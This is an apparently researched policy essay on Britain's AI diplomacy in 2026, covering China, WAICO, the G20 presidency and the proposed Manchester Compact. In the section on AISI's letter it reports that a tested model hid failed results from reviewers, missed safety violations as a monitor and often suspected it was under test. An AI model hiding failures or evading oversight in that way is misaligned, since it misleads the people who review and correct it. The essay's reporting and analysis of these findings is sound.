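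Starmer went to Beijing in January 2026, between the two rounds. Xi Jinping urged him to expand cooperation in education, finance, AI and low-carbon industry, according to CGTN (2026). The UK government's account, *PM meeting with President Xi Jinping of China* (2026), does not mention AI. The two governments also agreed to resume a high-level security dialogue and to hold new rounds of their strategic and economic talks within the year, according to *Starmer's China visit yields long list of positive outcomes* (Zhang, 2026).

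Yvette Cooper, the foreign secretary, followed in June. She held the strategic dialogue with Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Beijing, then became the first British foreign secretary to visit southern China in 20 years when she went to Shenzhen. She told a business audience there that growing cooperation on technology and AI was a main reason for her trip, according to *Businesses welcome UK foreign secretary's south China visit* (2026), from the state website China.org.cn. She also met local researchers. Liu, a robotics specialist who took part, thought afterwards that Britain's strengths in science, law and governance could help shape the rules for AI. For readers at home, *Foreign Secretary completes landmark trip to China and India*, a press release reproduced by Rawat (2026), presented the trip as a way to "bolster UK security".

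British ministers tend to leave this contact out when describing their AI diplomacy. Lloyd's answer of March 2026 listed partnerships with Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United States, but not the dialogue with China. On 23 June, five weeks after the second round, a peer told the Lords that any international agreement would depend on Chinese and American willingness. According to the Lords record, the minister replied by talking about growth zones and public investment in British AI. In September the UK government's *PM call with President Xi of China* (2026) reported that Burnham and Xi had talked about growth, shared global challenges, Ukraine, Hong Kong and human rights. It did not mention AI. Two weeks later Burnham told the UN that Britain could bring people together on AI.

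These summaries are short, so the leaders may have discussed AI privately, in which case Downing Street chose not to say so. Chinese state media, by contrast, have an incentive to publicize such talks, because reports of cooperation with an American ally make American restrictions look less effective. The two governments probably talk more than Downing Street reports but less than Chinese state media suggest.

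Blaise Metreweli, the head of the British intelligence service MI6, has recently been much more open to cooperation with Beijing. She called for it on hotlines for AI crises in a speech in Doha on 5 December 2026, but announced no agreement, according to Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6's chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026).

Experts have gone further than their governments. In November 2026 a programme of the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led body, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026). Zeng is the scientist China nominated for the first International AI Safety Report, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh works at Cambridge. The contributors included people from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and the British Standards Institution, as well as Wendy Hall of Southampton University. The governance chapter assesses how ready 24 countries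 are for the risks of frontier AI, and finds that fewer than 30% have stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report recommends that governments coordinate their safety tests and share incident reports.

That project includes Chinese companies, which AISI's report does not. It left out military AI and does not represent any government. British experts are evidently still welcome in Chinese forums, but the Chinese side organised this project.

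Britain already limited joint research with China before it moved closer to Washington. Chinese scientists need security clearance to work on certain sensitive subjects at British universities, and ministers can block deals that pass sensitive technology abroad. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. Singer, who favours talking to China, also wanted Britain to screen technical exchanges on AI safety in case they improved China's AI. Talks about emergencies and testing methods can go ahead under such rules, but exchanges involving the inner workings of a model would be much harder.

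### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile founded its own institution. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier. The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

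By mid-August the organisation had 38 signatories. Xi had told the accompanying summit that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" rather than one country's solo performance. Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps (*China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026)). The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presented the American-led G20 statement of September as a "better offer" to developing countries, although China had also agreed to it.

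WAICO hardly exists yet. In November China became the first of the 38 countries to approve the agreement domestically. China says the organisation will focus on practical partnerships and building AI skills in poorer countries (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). This work differs from testing frontier models or agreeing on what makes them dangerous, so WAICO does not directly replace anything Britain runs. Brazil and Indonesia, which are among its founders, also have experts on the panel of the International AI Safety Report.

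Neither Xinhua nor AsiaOne names Britain among the founders, and ministers do not seem to have said publicly whether Britain would join, send observers or stay away. Silence is probably the easiest policy for a government that wants Chinese help at the G20 and American models for AISI, but it will become harder to maintain if Washington makes countries choose.

### What the dates rule out

China's absences from this work began on these dates:

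- **2 November 2023:** the testing agreement at Bletchley, which Britain designed for its allies.
- **21 May 2024:** the Seoul leaders' session and the plan for a network of institutes.
- **22 May 2024:** the Seoul ministers' statement, which China chose not to sign.
- **September 2024:** the guidelines on military AI, which it also chose not to sign.
- **21 November 2024:** the first meeting of the network.

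Britain's refusal in Paris, AISI's new name and the technology deal all came in 2025, so none of them can have caused an absence that began in 2024 or earlier. Britain was in a sense already moving towards Washington by then, because its closest work on AI had been with allies since Bletchley. If critics blame that earlier move for the absence, they concede that 2025 was not the turning point and that Bletchley was part of the problem.

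American policy explains some of the list. Washington convened the network's first meeting and had strong reasons to keep Chinese officials away from the testing of American models. But that policy does not explain why China attended the Seoul ministers' meeting and declined to sign the statement, which it was free to do.

Chinese strategy is a better explanation there. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before Britain hosted its first summit at Bletchley, so Beijing was already promoting its own programme. China has since signed declarations about access, development and trust in Paris and New Delhi, and declined more specific texts on dangerous capabilities and military use, both negotiated in Seoul. These decisions match the content of the documents more closely than they match the host. With so few cases this is only a rough fit, but it would also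 explain why China signed at Bletchley, where the text was about danger but committed signatories to almost nothing.

The United States and China also need a go-between less than they did. In September 2026 they agreed to keep talking about AI safety and discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

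Britain has not hosted or co-hosted one of these summits since Seoul in May 2024. Hosting would have passed to France and India whatever Britain did, so some of what looks like lost influence is only the normal change of host, which weakens the critics' case. The defence is weaker too, because China's signatures in Paris and New Delhi show that it was willing to accept French and Indian hosts, but nobody has tested since Seoul whether it would still come to a summit in Britain and sign what Britain had drafted.

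On 4 November 2026, China came closest to complaining that Britain had damaged its standing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had said that China was "highly likely" to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that such claims would "damage the UK's credibility in global cooperation on AI safety governance", and accused Britain of trying to suppress China's AI development (Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026)). Beijing usually accuses Washington of such suppression, so Chinese officials may now see the two countries as more alike. But Mao was responding to a warning about Chinese hackers, and Britain was publishing such warnings well before 2025. She did not mention Paris, AISI's name or the technology deal.

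## Whether Washington and Beijing will accept Britain as a broker in 2027

China has attended most of the AI meetings Britain invited it to, and has signed declarations when they were general enough. Andy Burnham wants more than that from Britain's G20 presidency, which ends with a leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027. On 30 November 2026 he told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that he hoped to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the presidency.

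### The Manchester Compact

The Compact would rest on four "guardrails", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
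- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham told the committee that the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". He said Britain had no monopoly on wisdom and that he was starting a conversation. He also praised Rishi Sunak for setting up AISI, which he called a "global asset".

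In setting out the guardrails, Burnham did not say whether a Chinese developer would report an incident to Beijing, to other governments or to everyone. He also did not say who counts as independent, or what happens to a company that fails a check. AISI may answer some of these questions in the proposed international standards it is due to publish before the G20 leaders meet in Miami. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) dates that meeting to 14 and 15 December, only two weeks after Burnham spoke. Governments can hardly negotiate technical standards in that time, and Downing Street has promised the proposals only "for discussion".

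Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. His wording was broader than that of Peter Kyle, who promised in 2025 to share AISI's research "with our allies", but nobody has said whether China could take up the offer. AI companies can also ask AISI for independent evaluations. At home, Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget provided another £500 million for work that includes testing frontier models and defending public services against cyber-attacks.

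Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Even so, Britain will seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Britain will therefore be asking other countries to accept independent checks that it does not require by law. This makes it a weaker example to them, but also gives Washington less to object to.

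Liam Byrne, an MP whose committee had published a report on AI safety a fortnight earlier, pointed out to Burnham that voluntary checks have limits. He said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the companies would really accept the new principles. Burnham, who had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before, replied that some people in the industry were themselves worried and had told him that governments needed to intervene. But a company that wants governments to intervene may still want to control what outsiders publish about it.

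### AISI's letter to the prime minister

Burnham based his warning on a four-page letter he had received the previous day and asked AISI to publish. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), told him that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They thought it highly uncertain whether AI could go on to build more capable AI without human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement.

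They worried that AI systems would do more of the development work just as people became less able to monitor it. "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them," they wrote, but they stressed that they were "highly uncertain". They also said there were "no known methods" to ensure that a model always does what its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems.

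Faisal gives some of their evidence. AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued the AI its research agents used in September at about twice its human researchers' pay, excluding shares. AISI had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which hid failed results from reviewers. When the model reviewed transcripts itself, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. In 85% of runs, it suspected that it was being tested.

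The directors were a little more cautious than some of the coverage suggested. Reuters reported them as saying that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, Burnham says those words himself, between two quotations from the letter.

AISI's criticism of an American model helps Britain's case as a broker, because Britain can say that it reports what it finds about an ally's products. Officials in Washington, who held up AISI's access to new models as recently as September, may like this less.

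### How the G20 differs from Bletchley

China and the United States both belong to the G20, so neither needs an invitation. Getting both to attend was Bletchley's clearest success, but their attendance at Manchester will prove little about whether they accept Britain as a broker.

Agreement is harder because G20 leaders adopt a text only if everyone accepts it. The group has no founding treaty and takes no votes. The country in the chair sets the agenda and drafts the text, which officials then negotiate over many months. The United States and China can each block the Compact or quietly weaken it. So can Russia, which was not at Bletchley and which Burnham attacked by name at the UN in September.

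A chair can go ahead without full agreement. When Russia and China objected to wording on Ukraine in early 2023, India published summaries in its own name that recorded their dissent. In November 2025, South Africa secured a leaders' declaration even though the United States boycotted the summit. But American and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading models, so a Compact without either country would leave out many of the systems it is meant to cover.

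Burnham also can't easily repeat Sunak's method of giving everyone a general text, then settling the practical details with allies on the second day. He could still try something similar by asking all members to endorse the four guardrails and a smaller group to agree to carry out the checks. If China is again outside the smaller group, Manchester will have repeated the Bletchley arrangement on a larger scale.

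A general text would not be new, because the United States and China both endorsed the G20's non-binding AI principles at Osaka in 2019, during Trump's first term. Those principles covered transparency, safety and accountability. To count as an advance, the Compact needs at least one commitment that other countries can check.

Even a strong Compact would not be binding. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, notes that the G20 cannot compel its members, but that governments cite its language when they act at home. Washington and Beijing therefore have a reason to argue over wording even when it carries no penalty.

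### Gordon Brown's example

Politico compared Burnham with Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, according to a summary on the Greek news site Enikos. Brown brought the members together in London in April 2009 to strengthen financial regulation after the crash. Burnham hopes to do the same for AI, starting with agreement on technical standards.

Politico also listed the obstacles facing Burnham: American reservations, Chinese ambitions, upheaval inside his own government, warnings from technology companies and a very tight timetable. He said on 30 November that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had risen up the agenda since July. His more technically minded colleagues scorned the remark in their WhatsApp groups, because he had needed persuading to put a separate AI minister in the cabinet. Foreign governments may reasonably wonder how committed he is to a priority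 he adopted so recently.

Brown had an advantage in April 2009 because the financial crisis had already hurt every G20 member, and each government wanted the others to spend money and regulate their banks. AI has already caused some harm too. Downing Street thinks AI tools enabled a recent attack that forced services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions, and British organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But the loss of control that AISI fears has not happened, and the United States and China, which have the most influence over whether it does, are competing to build the systems.

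Brown's summit also created the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. Stan reports that the board's chair told G20 finance ministers in late summer 2026 that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. The United States has asked the G20 not to create a similar board for AI.

Brown was not the only go-between in 2009. When France and China disagreed over whether to endorse a list of tax havens, Barack Obama found the compromise, according to his aides. The chair provides the venue and a draft, but a more powerful leader can still do the brokering.

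### What Washington wants from the G20

A White House official told Reuters on 1 September that the United States would press other G20 members not to set up new organisations to oversee AI. Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios were hosting G20 officials that day in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Kratsios credited American progress to "flexible policy frameworks". David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, told the ministers that "a thicket of laws" already applied to AI (Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*). Canada had signalled that it would argue for more attention to safety and public trust.

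The Americans mostly got their way in the consensus statement of 2 September, in which ministers favoured existing regulators over new ones. Britain and China both agreed to it, so Burnham starts from a text his own government accepted three weeks before he called for global standards at the UN.

His Compact can fit within that statement if each country uses a body it already has. AISI could check British developers, its American counterpart CAISI American ones, and China's institute Chinese ones. They could agree on methods and publish comparable results without creating a new organisation. But the more each country checks only its own companies, the less the others learn and the less reason they have to trust the results.

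The Trump administration had not settled its own policy by September either. Curi reports that the administration had finished, but not published, a framework for reviewing some frontier models before release. It was also debating an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The administration therefore objects less to checking models than to foreigners or international bodies doing it, which also fits its decision that month to make AISI wait its turn.

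Curi also describes a struggle for influence between Lutnick's Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI and export controls, and Kratsios's science office. The White House dismissed this as "fake news". If it is true, Burnham has two offices to persuade, and both have been tough on Britain. Lutnick ordered the June ban that cut off British users of Anthropic's models, and Kratsios justified the pause in the Technology Prosperity Deal.

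Burnham chose his words with Trump in mind. He told the committee that there were not enough "guardrails, to use President Trump's phrase", and that it helped if everyone was "talking the same language". The tactic is sensible, but Trump had told the UN in September that he rejected any global scheme to control AI, and using the same word does not settle who does the checking. Burnham's UN speech also included a disinformation centre (Stan), and the Trump administration readily accuses European governments of censorship on that subject.

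Washington will probably accept a sentence on human control, and perhaps one on reporting incidents. It is much less likely to give foreign experts a right to enter American laboratories. The best sign that its position was shifting would be CAISI endorsing AISI's standards, because CAISI has instructions to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

### What Beijing might accept

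China's embassy would not say beforehand whether it would attend the Chapel Hill meeting, but Chinese representatives were in the audience. China then backed the ministers' statement on AI, even though its main rival, the United States, had led work on the text and was chairing the meeting. Britain's closeness to Washington is therefore unlikely to stop China from accepting a general text at a meeting Britain chairs, though an agreement with inspections would require much more trust.

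The Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, covered Burnham's announcement the next day. Zhang (2026), in *英国首相宣布设立人工智能内阁委员会* ("British prime minister announces AI cabinet committee"), reported without criticism Burnham's fear that people might not understand or control an AI that improves itself, his call for countries to act together, and the offer to evaluate companies' models. The article did not mention the Manchester Compact or the G20. It was short, so the omission may mean nothing. Still, Chinese readers would have learned about a domestic committee and a general appeal, but not about Britain's plan to chair an agreement.

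Zhang's article also complicates the argument that AISI's new name put Beijing off. Zhang used the Chinese word *anquan* for the institute, which means both "safety" and "security", so the change that caused so much comment in London doesn't show up in that translation. Chinese diplomats read English and will have noticed the new name, but it probably matters less to them than AISI's closeness to American agencies.

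Burnham's own wording may cause more difficulty. He said in his published statement that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". He presumably meant governments rather than technology companies, but a Chinese official could read it as a claim that Beijing should have no say. If Britain wants to act as a broker, it would be wise to drop the word "elected" before drafting starts.

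The promise to keep AI away from bad actors is a larger problem. Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate their models "in the hands of good actors". Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, including bad actors. At Bletchley, Wu Zhaohui defended open release and the right of all nations to use AI. Beijing might reasonably suspect that a rule about bad actors would be used first against Chinese open models, and then to justify American limits on chip sales to China.

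The difficulty with independent checks is who chooses the experts. If the Compact lets each government choose its own, China could sign easily and change very little. If it requires foreign experts, China and the United States would both have to let outsiders study systems that their companies and perhaps their armed forces depend on. Incident reporting looks more promising, because a government can disclose that a system escaped its operators' control without revealing how the system works.

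China also has a better alternative to a British text than it had in 2023, because it founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in July and can take its ideas there. However, the new body cannot commit the United States to anything.

### Whether the two powers still need a go-between

The United States and China don't need Britain to arrange meetings or carry messages, because their officials and leaders already discuss AI directly. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to keep talking about AI safety, and officials discussed a system for alerting each other to dangerous incidents. Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November.

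Washington and Beijing have also reached agreement without a broker. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi said that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Burnham's central principle, that humans must always retain control over AI systems, is broader but rests on a similar idea. If the two powers can agree on that idea directly, a British text repeating it would add little.

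Direct talks are fragile, however. The official talks on AI that Biden's government began in Geneva in May 2024 did not become a regular series, and American policy changed when Trump returned to office. A dispute over chips or Taiwan could interrupt the current talks too. The G20 meets every year regardless of the state of relations, and American and Chinese officials can talk at its working meetings without either side asking for a summit.

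A bilateral deal would also leave out other countries. If Washington and Beijing agree to alert each other when a model escapes control, they would have no obligation to tell Brazil, India or Britain. Britain could extend the deal to twenty countries, which neither power has much reason to do. It would then mediate more between the superpowers and the other members than between the superpowers themselves.

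Krasodomski rightly noted in his December comment for Chatham House that Burnham's plan needs the support of both the United States and China, but Britain does not have to secure that support itself. The most likely route to a meaningful Compact may be for American and Chinese officials to agree on wording in their own talks and then let Britain put it in the G20 text. Burnham could fairly claim that as a success for his presidency, though it would be weaker evidence that Britain had brokered anything.

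### The Paris Call and the Finnish declaration

France is also trying to lead. On 9 November 2026 Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is separate from the Paris declaration of 2025. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it. The signatories say that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

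OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed Macron's Paris Call. They promised to create mechanisms for shutting systems down, allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

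Britain probably did not sign either. Burnham joined Macron's call on AI that day, thanked him for his work, offered AISI's expertise and talked about the G20, according to the Prime Minister's Office (*PM call with President Macron of France*, 2026). Its press release does not mention the declaration. A prime minister would normally publicise signing an agreement on AI safety, but the release is only three paragraphs long, so the omission is not proof.

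The evidence is clearer for the September declaration led by Finland and Norway, which more than 20 countries joined. Its supporters want AI to stay under human control and companies to meet some mandatory requirements before releasing a model. Britain had not signed by 22 September, when campaigners urged Burnham to do so (Wingate 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). France did not join either, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

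Ten weeks later Burnham made human control the core principle of his own plan. Britain could defend not signing the Finnish text first, because a chair that has already committed itself to one group's demands may find it harder to draft for everyone. It is equally plausible that Britain wanted to avoid trouble with Washington. Those 20 or so governments are the most obvious supporters for Britain's Compact, but some of them may ask why they should join it after Britain declined to join their initiative.

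The Paris Call and the Finnish declaration each gained signatures quickly by going ahead without Washington and Beijing. Burnham has chosen a slower course, in the only one of the three forums where both must agree. He should expect to finish with weaker wording than Finland's, and it would be unfair to count that alone as failure. But if the wording is no stronger than Finland's and one of the two powers still refuses, he will have given up speed for no gain.

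### Signs of success and failure

Success on each of the four tests of convening capacity would look different at the G20 from how it looked at Bletchley.

| Test | Sign of success | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Both powers send AI specialists to the working meetings that Britain chairs during 2027 | One or both send only embassy staff, or skip the AI meetings |
| Signature | Both accept at least one duty that others can check, such as reporting serious incidents by a set date | Both sign a general line about human control, or Britain has to publish a chair's summary |
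| Follow-up | Both report incidents or compare test methods in 2028, after Britain has left the chair | The work stops when the British presidency ends, or one power leaves it |
| Acceptance of Britain as chair | Both send detailed comments on British drafts and argue about the content | One circulates a rival draft, or objects to Britain's role itself |

The first evidence will come from the Miami summit. The United States will still be chairing, so if the leaders' statement welcomes or even notes AISI's standards, Washington will have allowed it. If the statement only repeats September's preference for existing regulators, Burnham can try again in 2027, but he will know that Washington would not help him at the start.

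China's response to AISI's offer of help is also worth watching. Beijing could ask for a briefing on the proposed standards, or send people from its own institute to discuss them, without conceding anything. London would then have to decide whether the offer to "other countries" includes China, and Washington whether to object.

The signature test will be the easiest to misread. Both governments signed agreements at Bletchley and New Delhi that required almost nothing of them, and both backed the American-led statement in September. Another agreement of that kind would show only that Britain can still do what India and the United States did in 2026. A short Compact with a working system for reporting incidents would be worth more than a long one that covers all four guardrails in general terms.
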